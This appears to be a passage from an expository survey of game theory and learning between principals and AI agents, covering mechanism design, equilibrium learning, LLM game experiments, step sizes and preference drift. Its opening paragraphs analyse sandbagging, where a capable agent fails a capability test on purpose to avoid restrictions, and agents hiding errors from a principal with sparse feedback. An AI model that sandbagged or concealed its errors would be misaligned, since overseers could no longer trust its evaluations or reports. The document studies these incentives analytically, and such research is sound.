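An agent may also gain by deliberately doing badly on a test, which AI researchers call sandbagging. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) ask what a principal can achieve when it knows neither the agent's preferences nor its abilities. They assume an agent can hide an ability but can't fake one it lacks.

The value of testing then depends on how agents' ability and preferences are related. Suppose a test shows whether an agent can run a newsletter without supervision. If the more capable agents also have goals closer to the principal's, the principal can give more freedom to those that pass. The capable agents have no reason to fail on purpose, and the others can't pass. In the model, the principal does as well as if it had known each agent's ability and preferences from the start.

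If the more capable agents have goals further from the principal's, the principal would want to restrict the agents that pass the capability test. Those agents would then fail on purpose, and because a capable agent can always imitate a less capable one, the principal would learn nothing useful from the test. Bergemann and colleagues show that the principal can then do no better than give every agent the same set of permissions.

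A principal with several agents can also use what the agents know about each other. Bergemann and colleagues show that if the agents' beliefs about each other differ enough and rewards are free and unlimited, the principal can get any outcome it wants by scoring each agent's reports on the others. They present this as a benchmark, not a practical scheme.

Their general model also lets rewards depend on the agent's action and on the true state of the world. A principal with sparse feedback may never learn that state. If it instead bases rewards on how things appear, the agent again has a reason to hide its errors.

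## Learning rules that reach equilibrium, and the further step to efficiency

Folk theorems don't explain how a principal and an agent who have just met could come to expect the same plan. The two would have to arrive at one by watching each other and adjusting.

### Predicting the other player

The players could form beliefs about each other's strategies, update them with Bayes' rule and always play a best reply to those beliefs. Kalai and Lehrer proved in 1993 that if such players' beliefs contain a "grain of truth", their predictions become accurate as play goes on, and their behaviour approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the other's. Beliefs contain a grain of truth if they don't rule out anything that could actually happen. Giving the other player's true strategy any positive probability is enough. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic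 failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) builds on this theorem.

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 1, mutual defection gives 0, and a lone defector gets 2 while the cooperator gets −1. Each player thinks the other follows grim trigger with probability p and otherwise always defects. Cooperating in round 1 and then matching what the other did is worth p − (1 − p)(1 − δ). Defecting from the start is worth 2p(1 − δ). Cooperating is better when p is above (1 − δ)/δ, which is about 1% for δ = 0.99.

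If both players put p at 2%, both cooperate in round 1, conclude that the other follows grim trigger, and cooperate from then on. Each is in fact following grim trigger, cooperating until the other defects, so each player's beliefs included the other's actual strategy.

A small prior probability is enough because evidence accumulates. If a player assigns prior probability w to the true strategy, its total expected prediction error, measured by KL divergence, is at most ln(1/w), however long the game lasts. For w = 2%, that is about 3.9. But the bound doesn't determine when the errors occur. A principal who cooperates for 1,000 rounds and then defects can surprise an agent that predicted all 1,000 correctly.

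Without a grain of truth, the method can break down completely. Suppose the principal cooperates in odd rounds and defects in even ones. An agent that considers only grim trigger and constant defection will settle on grim trigger after round 1. If it cooperates in round 2 and the principal defects, both hypotheses are ruled out and Bayes' rule no longer gives a posterior.

### Nachbar's objection and Norman's reply

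Considering more strategies, the obvious remedy, can create a new problem. In the example, each player's best reply happened to be on the other's list. With a longer list, a player's best reply becomes a plan for telling many strategies apart, and that plan has to be on the other player's list too. Adding it changes the other player's best reply, which may then be missing from the first player's list.

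Nachbar showed in 1997 and 2005 that this difficulty is general. As Kang summarises the result, players can't both keep a grain of truth and reply perfectly after every possible history, including those that never occur.

Norman replied in 2022 that players only have to predict and respond well along the path the game actually takes. If the principal never misses a payment, the agent doesn't need an accurate forecast of what the principal would do after missing one.

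The objection still holds for a class that Norman calls MM* games. In these games, every player would get less than its minmax payoff if it committed to a single action and the others gave their best reply. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player whose choice is predictable loses to the best reply, whereas one that chooses at random breaks even on average. The prisoner's dilemma is not in this class, because a player that always defects gets 0, which is its minmax payoff.

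### Agents that sample from their beliefs

Kalai and Lehrer's players calculate exact best replies. Kang argues that agents built on language models don't, and that their behaviour is closer to the following rule:

1. Draw one strategy for the other player at random, according to current beliefs.
2. Plan the best reply to that strategy, as if it were certainly the right one.

When payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the loss from using a single draw is at most the probability that two independent draws differ. That probability is 0.18 for an agent that gives one strategy 90% and another 10%, and about 0.02 for one that gives them 99% and 1%. The loss therefore approaches zero as the agent becomes certain.

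Kang proves that if everyone uses this rule, actions are visible and the game is not MM*, then with probability 1 play eventually stays within a chosen margin of an approximate Nash equilibrium of the remaining game. Each player's list of strategies must be finite and include the other's true strategy, and players must carry out the plans they select. The probability that a player gives to strategies calling for a different plan must also go to zero as the game goes on. The theorem sets no limit on how many rounds it can take for play to reach this point.

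The true strategy is hard to put on the list when the other player is learning too. Kang checks the conditions for lists of eight simple strategies. For the prisoner's dilemma, these are grim trigger, constant defection and six repeating patterns. A player who faces grim trigger can rule out the other seven within four rounds. But an opponent who draws strategies from its own changing beliefs isn't following grim trigger, at least early on. The list would have to include the opponent's whole way of learning, which is itself a strategy.

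### When each player must also learn its own payoffs

Kang extends the theorem to players who don't know their payoffs. Each player sees everyone's actions but only its own payoff, which includes random noise from a distribution it knows. It keeps a finite list of possible payoff tables, which must include the true one. Before planning, it draws a table from this list as well as a strategy.

Suppose a player mistakenly gives probability α to strategies that would change its decision problem, and probability δₚ to payoff tables that would change it. Its plan is then at most 2α + 4δₚ worse than the best reply. With α = 2% and δₚ = 1%, the loss is at most 0.08. The player doesn't have to learn the payoffs of outcomes that don't affect its decisions.

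Neither player learns the other's payoffs, however, so the guarantee does not by itself cover a principal's hidden objectives. An agent paid by the word, for example, could learn exactly what each kind of report earns it without ever finding out which kind the principal finds useful. If the two shared a payoff and the agent could see it, the agent would learn the principal's payoffs by learning its own. But an agent with sparse feedback can't see that payoff in most rounds.

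### The experiments with Qwen 3.5-27B

Kang tested the theory with two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, an openly available language model, playing each other in five games. Besides the prisoner's dilemma, these included a game of coordination, a game in which two brands take turns to offer discounts, a game between a helper and a recipient who may or may not work, and a game between a seller who chooses quality and a buyer. The players used one of three decision rules:

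- **Direct choice.** The model picks an action, with its usual step-by-step reasoning switched off.
- **Predict, then act.** The model predicts the other player's next move and then picks its own.
- **Sample and plan.** The model names one strategy that the other player may be using. A program then simulates possible replies over many rounds and picks the best.

Every run lasted at least 200 rounds. After that, each round led to another with probability 0.75, so the players never knew which round would be the last. This probability is high enough to support cooperation in all five games. In Kang's prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and a lone defector gets 5, grim trigger can sustain cooperation once the probability reaches 0.4. The experiment also included matched games of fixed length, to separate the effect of an open-ended future from that of a long game.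 The success rates below come from rounds 190 to 200 of 20 runs with the random ending.

Reaching some equilibrium was easy when the payoffs were known. Kang counted a round as a success if the actions matched either a one-shot equilibrium or the cooperative one. All three rules scored 100% in every game, except that direct choice scored 0% in the game between seller and buyer.

The next test counted only one cooperative pattern. The prompt described the pattern and told the model to expect the other player to follow it. In every game, sample and plan scored at least 99.5% and the other two rules scored 0%. Looking one move ahead isn't enough, because cooperation benefits a player only through its effect on later rounds.

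In the third experiment, Kang hid the payoff tables. The players saw all actions, and each received a noisy report of its own payoff. The table gives the share of late rounds that matched the cooperative pattern.

| Game | Direct choice | Predict, then act | Sample and plan | Sample and plan, payoffs known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | 0% | 0% | 78.6% | 100% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0% | 15.0% | 72.7% | 99.5% |
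| Alternating discounts | 0% | 3.6% | 75.9% | 100% |
| Helper and recipient | 5.0% | 4.5% | 79.1% | 99.5% |
| Seller and buyer | 10.0% | 5.0% | 75.0% | 100% |

When any equilibrium action counted as correct, "sample and plan" still scored 100% in four of the games and 90.5% in the helper and recipient game. In that game, "direct choice" fell to 69.1% and "predict, then act" to 60.0%.

The rate of cooperation may be lower partly because players learn little about outcomes they rarely reach. A pair that mostly cooperates soon learns the payoff from cooperation, but each player keeps drawing almost arbitrary values for the payoff from defecting alone, and some of those values will make defecting look worthwhile.

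The learning task was also easier than the term "hidden payoffs" suggests. For every outcome, the list held nine possible payoffs, evenly spaced around the true one, so a player that considered them equally likely would start with an average equal to the true payoff. A formula updated these beliefs, and a program did the planning. The language model only had to infer which strategy on a list the other player was using, and it was given a strong hint about the answer. None of the three rules required the model to plan several rounds ahead on its own. The results are good evidence that this combination of model, formula and program can carry out a cooperative plan, but weaker evidence that a language model would find one by itself.

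### An equilibrium can be a bad outcome

Convergence to equilibrium doesn't guarantee a good result. In the grim trigger example, suppose both players assign grim trigger a probability of 0.5% instead of 2%. Both then defect in round 1, and from round 2 on, each correctly expects the other to defect. Their beliefs still contain the truth, and their play is an equilibrium. But they earn 0 per round instead of 1, and nothing that happens will give them a reason to change.

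Direct choice also appears to have led to mutual defection when the payoffs were hidden. In the prisoner's dilemma of Kang's third experiment, it scored 100% for equilibrium actions and 0% for cooperation.

Players needn't hold beliefs about each other at all. They can simply shift toward whatever has been paying well, as many reinforcement-learning programs do. Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues (2024), in *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion*, study a family of such rules called q-replicator dynamics. If a player uses strategy s with probability π(s) and that strategy is worth V(s) against the other player's current behaviour, the rule changes π(s) in proportion to

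π(s)^q × (V(s) − weighted average value of all the strategies),

where the weights are also proportional to π(s)^q. With q = 0, this is ordinary gradient ascent. With q = 1, it is the replicator rule from evolutionary biology, under which strategies that do better than average spread.

For example, suppose each player chooses between grim trigger and constant defection, with δ = 0.9. Let p now be the probability that each player uses grim trigger. Grim trigger is worth p − 0.1(1 − p) and defection 0.2p, so the replicator rule changes p in proportion to p(1 − p)(0.9p − 0.1). If p starts above 1/9, it rises toward 1 and the players end up cooperating, but if it starts below 1/9, it falls toward 0 and they end up defecting.

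Many more outcomes can attract learners when players have more strategies. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues let players base their actions on a limited number of recent rounds. When players are patient and see each other's actions, nearly every payoff in the folk theorem's range has an equilibrium close to it that attracts learners who start nearby. (The range here uses minmax payoffs for players who can't randomise.) In one such outcome, the players repeat a five-round cycle, both cooperating in three rounds and the row player cooperating alone in the other two. This gives them the same payoffs, 0.2 and 1.4, as the lottery described earlier. Another outcome gives each player only about 0.1.

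These learners don't need to know the payoffs, because they can estimate from experience which strategies do better. But they have to start near the equilibrium and take small steps. They then converge to it, or to strategies that produce the same play, with a probability as close to 1 as desired.

The same work proves a similar result for Q-learning, in which a player keeps a table of estimated long-run values for each action after each recent history. If both players' tables start close enough to the equilibrium values, the players are already following the equilibrium, and learning will probably never change the action that each player ranks highest.

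Askenazi-Golan and colleagues conclude that learning algorithms are prone to discover such outcomes, including high prices that competing sellers never agreed on. Their theorems support a weaker claim, that learners who get close to such an outcome tend to stay close. We don't yet know how large the region around each equilibrium is or how quickly learners converge within it. Knowing the sizes of those regions would help predict whether a principal and an agent are likely to end up with 1 each or 0.1 each.

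### A rule that searches for the highest total payoff

Marden, Young and Pao designed a learning rule that favours efficient outcomes. It is payoff-based, meaning each player uses only its own actions and payoffs. A player remembers a benchmark action and the payoff it brought, and is either content or discontent. Payoffs u lie between 0 and 1, and the designer chooses a small number ε and a constant c.

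1. A content player repeats its benchmark action, but tries another with probability ε^c. A discontent player picks an action at random.
2. If a content player's action and payoff both match its benchmark, nothing changes.
3. Otherwise, the player adopts its latest action and payoff as the new benchmark. It becomes content with probability ε^(1−u) and discontent if not.

A player is therefore more likely to become content when its payoff is high. To apply the rule to the prisoner's dilemma, we add 1 to every payoff and divide the result by 4. Each player then gets 0.5 if both cooperate and 0.25 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0.75 and the cooperator gets 0.

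Suppose ε is 0.01 and both players are discontent. If they happen to cooperate, both become content at once with probability 0.01^(0.5 + 0.5), or 1%. If they both defect, the probability is 0.01^(0.75 + 0.75), or 0.1%. If only one cooperates, it is about 0.3%. With two players, the exponent is 2 minus the total payoff, so the pair is most likely to settle where the total is highest.

Marden, Young and Pao prove that, as ε goes to zero, the players spend nearly all their time on the actions with the highest total payoff. The theorem requires that, whatever everyone is doing, any group of players can affect the payoff of somebody outside the group.

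This result is attractive for a principal with hidden objectives because the agent never has to learn θ. A dissatisfied principal starts to act at random, which changes the agent's payoff and makes the agent dissatisfied too. Both then keep searching until both are content.

The search is extremely slow, however. With two players, c = 3 is large enough for the theorem. At that value and ε = 0.01, a pair that has settled on mutual defection waits about 500,000 rounds on average before either player tries anything else. Even in the long run, the players cooperate in only about 54% of rounds, while one exploits the other in 36% and both defect in 10%. Reducing ε to 0.0001 raises cooperation to about 83% of rounds, but the average wait grows to 500 billion rounds. A principal with an effective horizon of 100 rounds would gain almost nothing at either value of ε.

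The rule also assumes that payoffs contain no noise. In the newsletter game, luck affects every result, so bad luck alone would keep making the players discontent. The report-writing assistant couldn't use the rule, because it doesn't see its payoff.

A selfish player can exploit someone who follows the rule. For example, the agent can defect, but cooperate for one round whenever defecting earns it less than 2. This keeps unsettling the principal until, by chance, the principal becomes content to cooperate while the agent defects. At ε = 0.01, that takes a few hundred rounds on average. The principal then accepts a payoff of −1 in every round until its next experiment, about a million rounds later. So the rule suits machines under one designer's control better than players with conflicting interests.

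### Haggling by optimistic hypotheses

Infra-Bayesian haggling is an informal proposal for agents that do pursue their own payoffs. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning in which a hypothesis can be incomplete and may specify only what the other player could do in each situation, without probabilities. The agent prepares for the worst case the hypothesis allows. This loosens the grain-of-truth requirement, because the agent can benefit from a hypothesis that correctly describes only part of the other player's behaviour.

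The agent knows its own payoffs and sees everyone's actions. It starts with a finite list of hypotheses and proceeds as follows:

1. Discard every hypothesis that the other players' actions have contradicted.
2. From the rest, keep those that promise the highest payoff.
3. Draw one of these at random, giving simpler hypotheses more weight.
4. Follow the best policy under that hypothesis until something contradicts it, then start again.

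In the prisoner's dilemma, both players start with the most optimistic hypothesis, that the other will cooperate while they defect. Both defect, so both hypotheses are wrong. The players then try hypotheses that promise slightly less, such as being able to defect in nine rounds out of ten, until their demands are compatible. Two similar players would probably arrive at mutual cooperation. If the agent has fewer ambitious hypotheses than the principal, it will lower its demands sooner and may accept a worse deal, such as a payoff of 0.2 for itself and 1.4 for the principal.

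Besides making compatible demands, the players must start cooperating at the same time. The proposal relies on "password hypotheses" for this. For example, a player may believe that once it has played a certain sequence of actions, the other will cooperate for as long as the first keeps cooperating. If only one player has finished its sequence, it cooperates alone and learns that its hypothesis was wrong. The players have to keep trying new sequences until both finish one in the same round.

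One part of the proposal has been proved. If some hypothesis on the list is true, a sufficiently patient agent gets at least nearly the payoff that hypothesis predicts. The proof assumes that the agent can undo the effects of its experiments. This assumption fails against a player using grim trigger, who would stop cooperating for good after a single attempt to exploit them.

The claims about efficiency are conjectures. The first is that if only one outcome is efficient, the probability that the players find it approaches 1 as their lists grow, provided that password hypotheses keep enough weight and vary enough in length. The second is that two-player games in general should end either close to an efficient outcome or with one player getting only what it can guarantee itself while the other gives its best reply. So far the proposal covers only hypotheses without probabilities, and there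 is no estimate of how many rounds the haggling would take.

With three players, haggling can miss an efficient outcome. Suppose each player asks for 1, 2 or 3 points. All three get what they ask for if the first two ask for 3 and the third asks for 1, or if the first two ask for 1 and the third asks for 3. If the first two ask for 2, they get it and the third gets nothing. With any other combination, nobody gets anything. Everyone starts by asking for 3. If all three lower their demands at about the same pace, the first two soon ask for 2 and get it, so they stop. The result is 2, 2 and 0, although 3, 3 and 1 was available.

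## How fast one agent should update

In the haggling example, the result depended on how fast each player lowered its demands. An agent's pace also matters when the agent is the only one learning. Suppose the principal's comments don't depend on anything the agent does. The principal has an ideal length for the weekly report, which is 6 pages, and the agent's first estimate is 4. Each comment names a length that is right on average but has an error with a standard deviation of 1 page. After each comment, the agent updates its estimate x by the rule

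x ← x + η(comment − x)

where η is the step size.

### Steps that shrink

With a constant step size of η = 0.1, each comment removes a tenth of the remaining gap on average, so the average estimate approaches 6 pages. But each comment also adds a tenth of its own error. If σ² is the variance of that error, the long-run variance of the estimate is ησ²/(2 − η), or about 0.053 here. The estimate keeps fluctuating around 6 with a standard deviation of 0.23 pages, however many comments arrive.

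The agent can keep reducing this noise by taking a smaller step after each comment. If its steps are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, its estimate is the plain average of all the comments, and the estimate's standard deviation falls to 0.1 pages after 100 comments.

Steps can also shrink too fast. Suppose the agent uses step sizes of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. On average, the first comment leaves 3/4 of the gap, the second leaves 8/9 of that, and the third leaves 15/16 of what remains. The product of these fractions approaches 1/2, so the average estimate rises from 4 pages toward 5 but never passes it.

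Robbins and Monro gave a procedure for such problems in 1951. The classical proof that it converges requires two conditions on the steps:

η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … = ∞ and η₁² + η₂² + η₃² + … < ∞

*Fast Compute for ML Optimization* (2026) explains that an infinite sum of steps lets the learner reach any target, while a finite sum of their squares controls the variance. In the example, the steps 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, … add up to only 0.645, too little to close the gap. Constant steps have an infinite sum, but so do their squares, so the noise never dies out. The steps 1, 1/2, 1/3, … meet both conditions.

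The requirement that the squared step sizes have a finite sum is stricter than some purposes need. *Revisiting Step-Size Assumptions in Stochastic Approximation* (2024) proves error bounds for step sizes that shrink as n^(−ρ), for any ρ between 0 and 1. That range includes 1/√n, whose squares have an infinite sum.

An agent can meet both conditions and still learn slowly, especially when feedback is sparse. Suppose comments arrive in a random 10% of rounds, and the agent uses a step of 1/t, where t is the number of rounds so far. On average, 47% of the original gap remains after 1,000 rounds and about 100 comments, and 24% remains after a million rounds. If t were the number of comments instead, the first comment would remove the whole gap on average.

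According to *The Root Finding Problem Revisited* (2025), steps of a/n give the usual convergence rate of 1/√n in a problem like this one only if a is above 1/2. The agent that counts rounds takes a step of about 0.1/n at its nth comment, which is far too small. It is safer to take somewhat larger steps and average the resulting estimates, a method Polyak and Juditsky analysed in 1992. In the long run, this is as precise as using the best choice of a.

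### Objectives that drift

The Robbins-Monro conditions are designed for a fixed target. Suppose instead that the ideal length changes at random each round, with a standard deviation s of 0.01 pages, and that a comment arrives every round. An agent that averages all its comments gives the oldest as much weight as the newest, so its steps shrink as comments accumulate. After n rounds, its mean squared error is about σ²/n + s²n/3. The error falls to about 0.012 after 170 rounds, then rises to 0.33 after 10,000 because the steps have become too small to keep up with the changes in the ideal length.

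A constant step size works better here. Let p be the probability that a comment arrives in a given round, and let V be the long-run mean squared error.

1. The drift adds s² to the error every round.
2. When a comment arrives, the agent keeps a share 1 − η of its old error and adds a share η of the comment's error. V becomes (1 − η)²V + η²σ².
3. In the long run, the average reduction equals the average increase, so pη(2 − η)V = s² + pη²σ².
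4. When η is small, 2 − η is close to 2, and V ≈ (ησ² + s²/(pη))/2.

A larger step adds noise to the estimate but keeps it closer to the target as the target moves. The total error from noise and lag is smallest when the two contribute equally, at η = s/(σ√p), where V is about sσ/√p.

| Comments arrive in | Step size | Long-run mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Every round | 0.01 (the best) | About 0.01 |
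| 1% of rounds | 0.01 | About 0.5 |
| 1% of rounds | 0.1 (the best) | About 0.1 |

An agent that gets feedback less often should take larger steps, because the target moves further between comments. With larger steps, making comments 100 times rarer raises the error only tenfold, whereas keeping the old step size would make the error five times as large as necessary.

The best step also depends on the kind of drift. Random changes partly cancel, but steady growth would leave the estimate behind by s/η, the growth per round divided by the step, if the agent received a comment every round. If the ideal length grew by 0.01 pages per round, an agent with a step of 0.01 would be a full page short, and its mean squared error would be about 1, compared with 0.01 under random drift. The best step against this growth is about 0.074, which reduces the error to about 0.06. Under random drift, this larger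 step would give an error of about 0.04. That is four times the minimum, but much less than the error of about 1 that the agent would risk with the smaller step if the growth were steady.

Cutler, Drusvyatskiy and Harchaoui (2021), in *Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift*, prove a similar bound for a much wider class of problems. Their bound has a term for the starting error, which fades, and terms for noise and drift. No step size can make the noise and drift terms both arbitrarily small. They also find that when drift is small compared with noise, the agent should start with large steps and gradually lower them toward the best constant step size. Each stage of their schedule moves the step size halfway to that constant, so an agent going from 0.5 to 0.1 would use 0.3, 0.2 and then 0.15.

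Khodadadian (2026), in *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points*, proves that for moderate amounts of drift, a well-chosen constant step size comes within a constant factor of the best worst-case error any method can achieve. This includes methods that can use future observations.

Errors that persist from one comment to the next make tracking harder. Suppose the principal's mood carries over, so that successive errors have a correlation of 0.5, errors two comments apart have a correlation of 0.25, and so on. In Khodadadian's bound, this has the same effect as tripling the variance of the comments. The best step falls by a factor of about 1.4, and the bound on the error roughly doubles.

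For an agent that does not know s or σ, Khodadadian suggests running several estimates with different step sizes and giving more weight to those that have predicted well. The added error from combining them grows only with the logarithm of their number. But comparing the estimates requires extra unbiased observations of the target, and an agent with sparse feedback has few.

### Regret when preferences change

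When preferences change, an assistant can have no ordinary regret and still be wrong half the time, as in the assistance game where the two words swapped meanings halfway through. *ANACONDA* (2022) therefore argues for dynamic regret, which compares the learner with the best action in each round. Tracking regret falls between ordinary and dynamic regret because its benchmark can change only a limited number of times.

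*Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits* (Saha and Gupta, 2021) studies an agent that offers two options per round and learns which one the principal prefers. If the preferences switch S times in T rounds, the best achievable dynamic regret grows as √(ST), ignoring logarithmic factors and the number of options. If they change gradually by a total of V, it grows as V^(1/3) × T^(2/3).

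If the number of switches is fixed, the average loss still goes to zero as the interaction gets longer. But if the principal switches every 100 rounds, S is T/100, and the average loss stays around 0.1 however long the interaction lasts, again ignoring constants. Gradual change of 0.001 per round gives the same result. In the worst case, no agent's average dynamic regret can go to zero if the principal keeps changing at a steady rate.

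The loss also depends on what counts as the best option. *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits Under a Weighted Borda Criterion* (2024) scores each option by a weighted average of how often it beats the others. The dynamic regret is then at least of order V^(1/4) × T^(3/4). For gradual change of 0.001 per round, this means an average loss of about 0.18 instead of 0.1.

When a user's preferences change, an agent makes far fewer mistakes if the user corrects it explicitly. In *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026) consider a user who switches preferences at most K times and names the right action after every mistake. If there is no other uncertainty, an agent that updates immediately makes at most about K mistakes.

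Liang and colleagues also prove that an agent that only asks questions beforehand can make mistakes in a constant share of rounds, because it asks only when it is unsure, and after a switch it is confident and wrong. That result depends on the agent never asking while confident. Suppose instead that it asks every m rounds, however confident it is. Suppose also that the wanted kind of report switches about every 1,000 rounds, and that the agent loses 0.5 points for each question and 1 point for each wrong report. It then loses 0.5/m points per round by asking. Each switch goes unnoticed for about m/2 rounds, which loses another m/2,000 points per round. The total loss is smallest, at about 0.03 points per round, when the agent asks about every 32 rounds. An agent that never checked would eventually be wrong about half the time.

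### How AI systems handle changing users

Liang and colleagues tested agents on household tasks with 40 simulated users and on online shopping with 20. The agents learned each user's preferences, then learned again after the researchers changed those preferences. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed correctly in tests without feedback after each learning phase.

| Agent | Household, original preferences | Household, changed preferences | Shopping, original preferences | Shopping, changed preferences |
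|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Asks before acting | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Learns from corrections | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Does both | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

In the household tasks, the agent that only asked beforehand did worse after the change than the agent with no memory. It rarely asked questions during the second learning phase, even though it was often wrong. In the shopping tasks, it did much better than the agent with no memory, so keeping old memories without corrections isn't always harmful.

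An agent that raises its step size after a surprise may also forget things that are still true. A principal who starts to want longer reports probably still wants accurate ones. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) calls this mix of changed and unchanged preferences partial stationarity. Its method keeps a running average of its prediction errors for each user. When an error exceeds that average, the method raises its uncertainty about the features that produced the wrong prediction and leaves its other beliefs unchanged.

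The test was to choose among responses from 21 language models for 1,500 users, with simulated changes in preferences. When the changes were moderate, the method scored 4.0 points higher out of 100 than always picking the response with the best predicted rating. When preferences were stable, the two did about equally well. The method also scored 3 to 10 points higher than methods that forget everything at the same rate. Its running average gives the latest error a weight of 70%, so it can react to a change after one interaction. It can also mistake noise for a change, and it became less certain after about 40% of interactions.

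Sometimes the principal's preferences change without the principal saying so. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) contains six months of generated conversations for each of 360 simulated users. A user might mention becoming a chief executive without adding that they now prefer direct advice to philosophical discussion. Models had to pick the response that fitted the user's current preferences from five options. The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, was right 52.8% of the time. When models were wrong about a changed preference, they picked the response that fitted the old preference in 29.2% of cases on average, compared with 25% if they had spread their errors evenly across the four wrong options.

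The accuracy figures are low partly because Li and colleagues kept only questions that five models had all answered wrongly without the conversations. Accuracy was on average only 2.7 percentage points lower for changed preferences than for unchanged ones, so most of the difficulty had other causes. A smaller test gives clearer evidence about updating. Given only the relevant conversations for 200 questions, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon answered 27.0% and 58.0% correctly. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised their scores by 22 and 11 points, so they had often failed to infer the change from the conversations alone.

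An agent shouldn't overhaul its beliefs after every life event either. Li and colleagues also followed 160 real people for 13 weeks and asked about preferences that a planned event might affect. Only 17.5% of events came with large changes in two to five of the six preferences each person had listed. After a life event, it may be better for the agent to ask a question than to change its estimate.

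Users form some preferences only after the agent shows them options. A traveller may realise they want checked luggage only after seeing a fare that includes it. *AcCoRD* (2026) tested five language models on shopping and travel tasks with simulated users. The models had the most trouble with these preferences and with wishes that no available option could satisfy. The strongest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, satisfied every preference in fewer than 30% of tasks. Prompting the models to reason about their uncertainty did not improve the results.

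### Learning that takes longer than the future matters

Even with a fixed objective, an agent can learn too slowly for an impatient principal. The report-writing assistant with two possible kinds of report needs about 48 rounds on average to become 95% confident. If its work became valuable only after exactly 48 rounds, the remaining rounds would carry δ⁴⁸ of the total discounted weight, which is 62% when δ = 0.99 and 9% when δ = 0.95. Some assistants get their comments early, so the average weight left at 95% confidence is higher, about 65% when δ = 0.99 and 18% when δ = 0.95.

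But the assistant is useful before then if it writes whichever kind has the higher count. The last column shows the average value of this to the principal, compared with 0.5 for guessing throughout.

| Discount factor | Effective horizon | Weight of the rounds after round 48 | Assistant's discounted average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 1,000 rounds | 95% | 0.99 |
| 0.99 | 100 rounds | 62% | 0.90 |
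| 0.95 | 20 rounds | 9% | 0.73 |
| 0.9 | 10 rounds | 0.6% | 0.65 |

The assistant writes about 14 unwanted reports on average in every row, but they matter far more to an impatient principal because they come early. Acting on weak evidence also matters more when the principal is impatient. When δ = 0.95, an assistant that kept guessing until it was 95% confident would earn only about 0.59 per round instead of 0.73.

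### Guarantees that require enough patience

Folk theorems have a similar limitation, because they can require very patient players. Suppose the players in the earlier prisoner's dilemma see each other's actions only in a random share p of rounds, and never see their payoffs. A player who defects once gains 1 immediately and, with probability p, loses 1 in every later round. Cooperation is worthwhile if δp ≥ 1 − δ, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/(1 + p).

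The threshold discount factor is 0.5 when the players always see each other's actions, 0.91 when they see them in 10% of rounds, and 0.9901 when they see them in 1%. For every positive p, some discount factor below 1 is high enough, so the folk theorem holds however rare the observations are. But two players with δ = 0.99 can't sustain constant cooperation if p is 1%, and they couldn't learn this from the theorem alone.

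Hörner and Takahashi (2016), in *How Fast Do Equilibrium Payoff Sets Converge in Repeated Games?*, study how quickly the payoffs players can reach in equilibrium approach the full range given by the folk theorem as the discount factor δ approaches 1. In the worst case, the gap shrinks as (1 − δ)^(1/2) under perfect monitoring and as (1 − δ)^(1/4) under imperfect public monitoring. At δ = 0.98, these expressions equal about 14% and 38%. Ignoring constants, a gap of 10% requires an effective horizon of 100 rounds under perfect monitoring and 10,000 under imperfect monitoring.

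Convergence is slowest for payoffs that hold some player exactly to its minmax level. Sufficiently patient players can reach payoffs strictly above that level exactly under perfect monitoring, but under imperfect monitoring they fall short by an amount that generally shrinks as (1 − δ)^(1/2), where δ is the discount factor. In a standard prisoner's dilemma with δ = 0.98, players who see each other's actions can reach the efficient outcome exactly, while players who see only noisy signals lose on the order of 14%. Hörner and Takahashi leave open the size of the constants, so the loss in a particular game could be much larger or smaller.

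Games with one informed player, such as the one between the two newspapers, also approach their limits slowly. Hörner and Takahashi note that Aumann and Maschler found a rate of (1 − δ)^(1/2) for these games under perfect monitoring, and that the rate (1 − δ)^(1/3) is prominent in Mertens's later work on imperfect monitoring. With a discount factor of δ = 0.99, the two rates are 10% and about 22%.

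*Rate of Convergence in Repeated Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2022) shows that when players have noisy signals, the gap to an efficient outcome can't shrink essentially faster than (1 − δ)^(1/2), even if they use private information or more complicated strategies. This holds if every signal is possible after every action and cooperation isn't already an equilibrium of the one-shot game. To stay close to full cooperation, the players must cooperate almost all the time, even after bad signals. Bad signals can therefore have only small consequences on average, and these deter only very patient players.

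The bound depends on 1 − δ divided by a measure of how much a deviation changes the signals. That measure is proportional to p, the share of rounds in which the players receive an informative signal. Players with δ = 0.999 who get a signal in 10% of rounds therefore have the same ratio as players with δ = 0.99 who get one every round. If players with δ = 0.99 get a signal in only 10% of rounds, the scale of the smallest possible gap rises from about 10% to about 32%, again ignoring constants.

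## When principal and agent learn at the same time

The comments in the last section didn't depend on what the agent did, so the agent could choose its step size from noise and drift alone. When the principal is learning too, each side's updates change what the other observes. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden point out in *The Stability of Human/Machine Learning Dynamics* that a single learner is guaranteed to be at a local optimum when it settles. Learners whose objectives depend on each other's choices have no similar guarantee.

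### Steps that are safe alone

Suppose the principal writes x pages of a newsletter and the agent writes u pages. The total should be θ pages, and the two share the cost ½(x + u − θ)². Neither knows θ yet, but after each issue both find out how many pages too long or too short it was. Each then follows the gradient of the cost with its own step size:

x ← x − η₁(x + u − θ) and u ← u − η₂(x + u − θ)

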